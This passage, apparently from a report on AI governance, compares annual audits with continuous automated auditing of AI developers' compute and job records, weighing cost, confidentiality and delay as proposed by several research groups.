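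### Once a year or all the time?

Gomez and colleagues compare several audit schedules. The main choice for these records is between an annual audit and *continuous auditing*, in which software checks controls automatically as the company works.

| | Annual audit | Continuous auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Less to set up, but staff have to find documents and answer questions each time | Expensive to build and maintain, with fewer requests to staff afterwards |
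| Confidentiality | Auditors can have access for a limited period | The audit system handles large amounts of sensitive data all year |
| Delay | Up to a year before anyone finds a problem | Almost none for problems that software can recognise |

An annual audit may come too late to resolve gaps in the records. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a developer could release three between audits. Software could flag a job without a project code on the day it starts, when the engineer responsible can still explain it. By the time of an annual audit, the engineer may have left and the detailed log may be gone.

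Software can't determine whether an experiment was really safety research, or whether a manager pressed someone to relabel it. Continuous matching therefore suits job numbers, hashes and chip-hours, while people could review classification and governance once a year. Gomez and colleagues would also audit more often after a serious incident, and run quick reviews of six to eight weeks when a new risk appears. The audit software needs auditing too, or a developer could hide a job by changing the rule that should flag it.

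Charnock and colleagues go further, asking for outside evaluators to work continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. This would be more expensive, and developers would have to trust outsiders with sensitive information all year. Brundage and colleagues would instead set the frequency of each check by how quickly its subject changes, and let a conclusion lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. If a developer replaced its scheduler in May, for example, the auditor's earlier conclusion about job records would not apply until she had tested the new scheduler.
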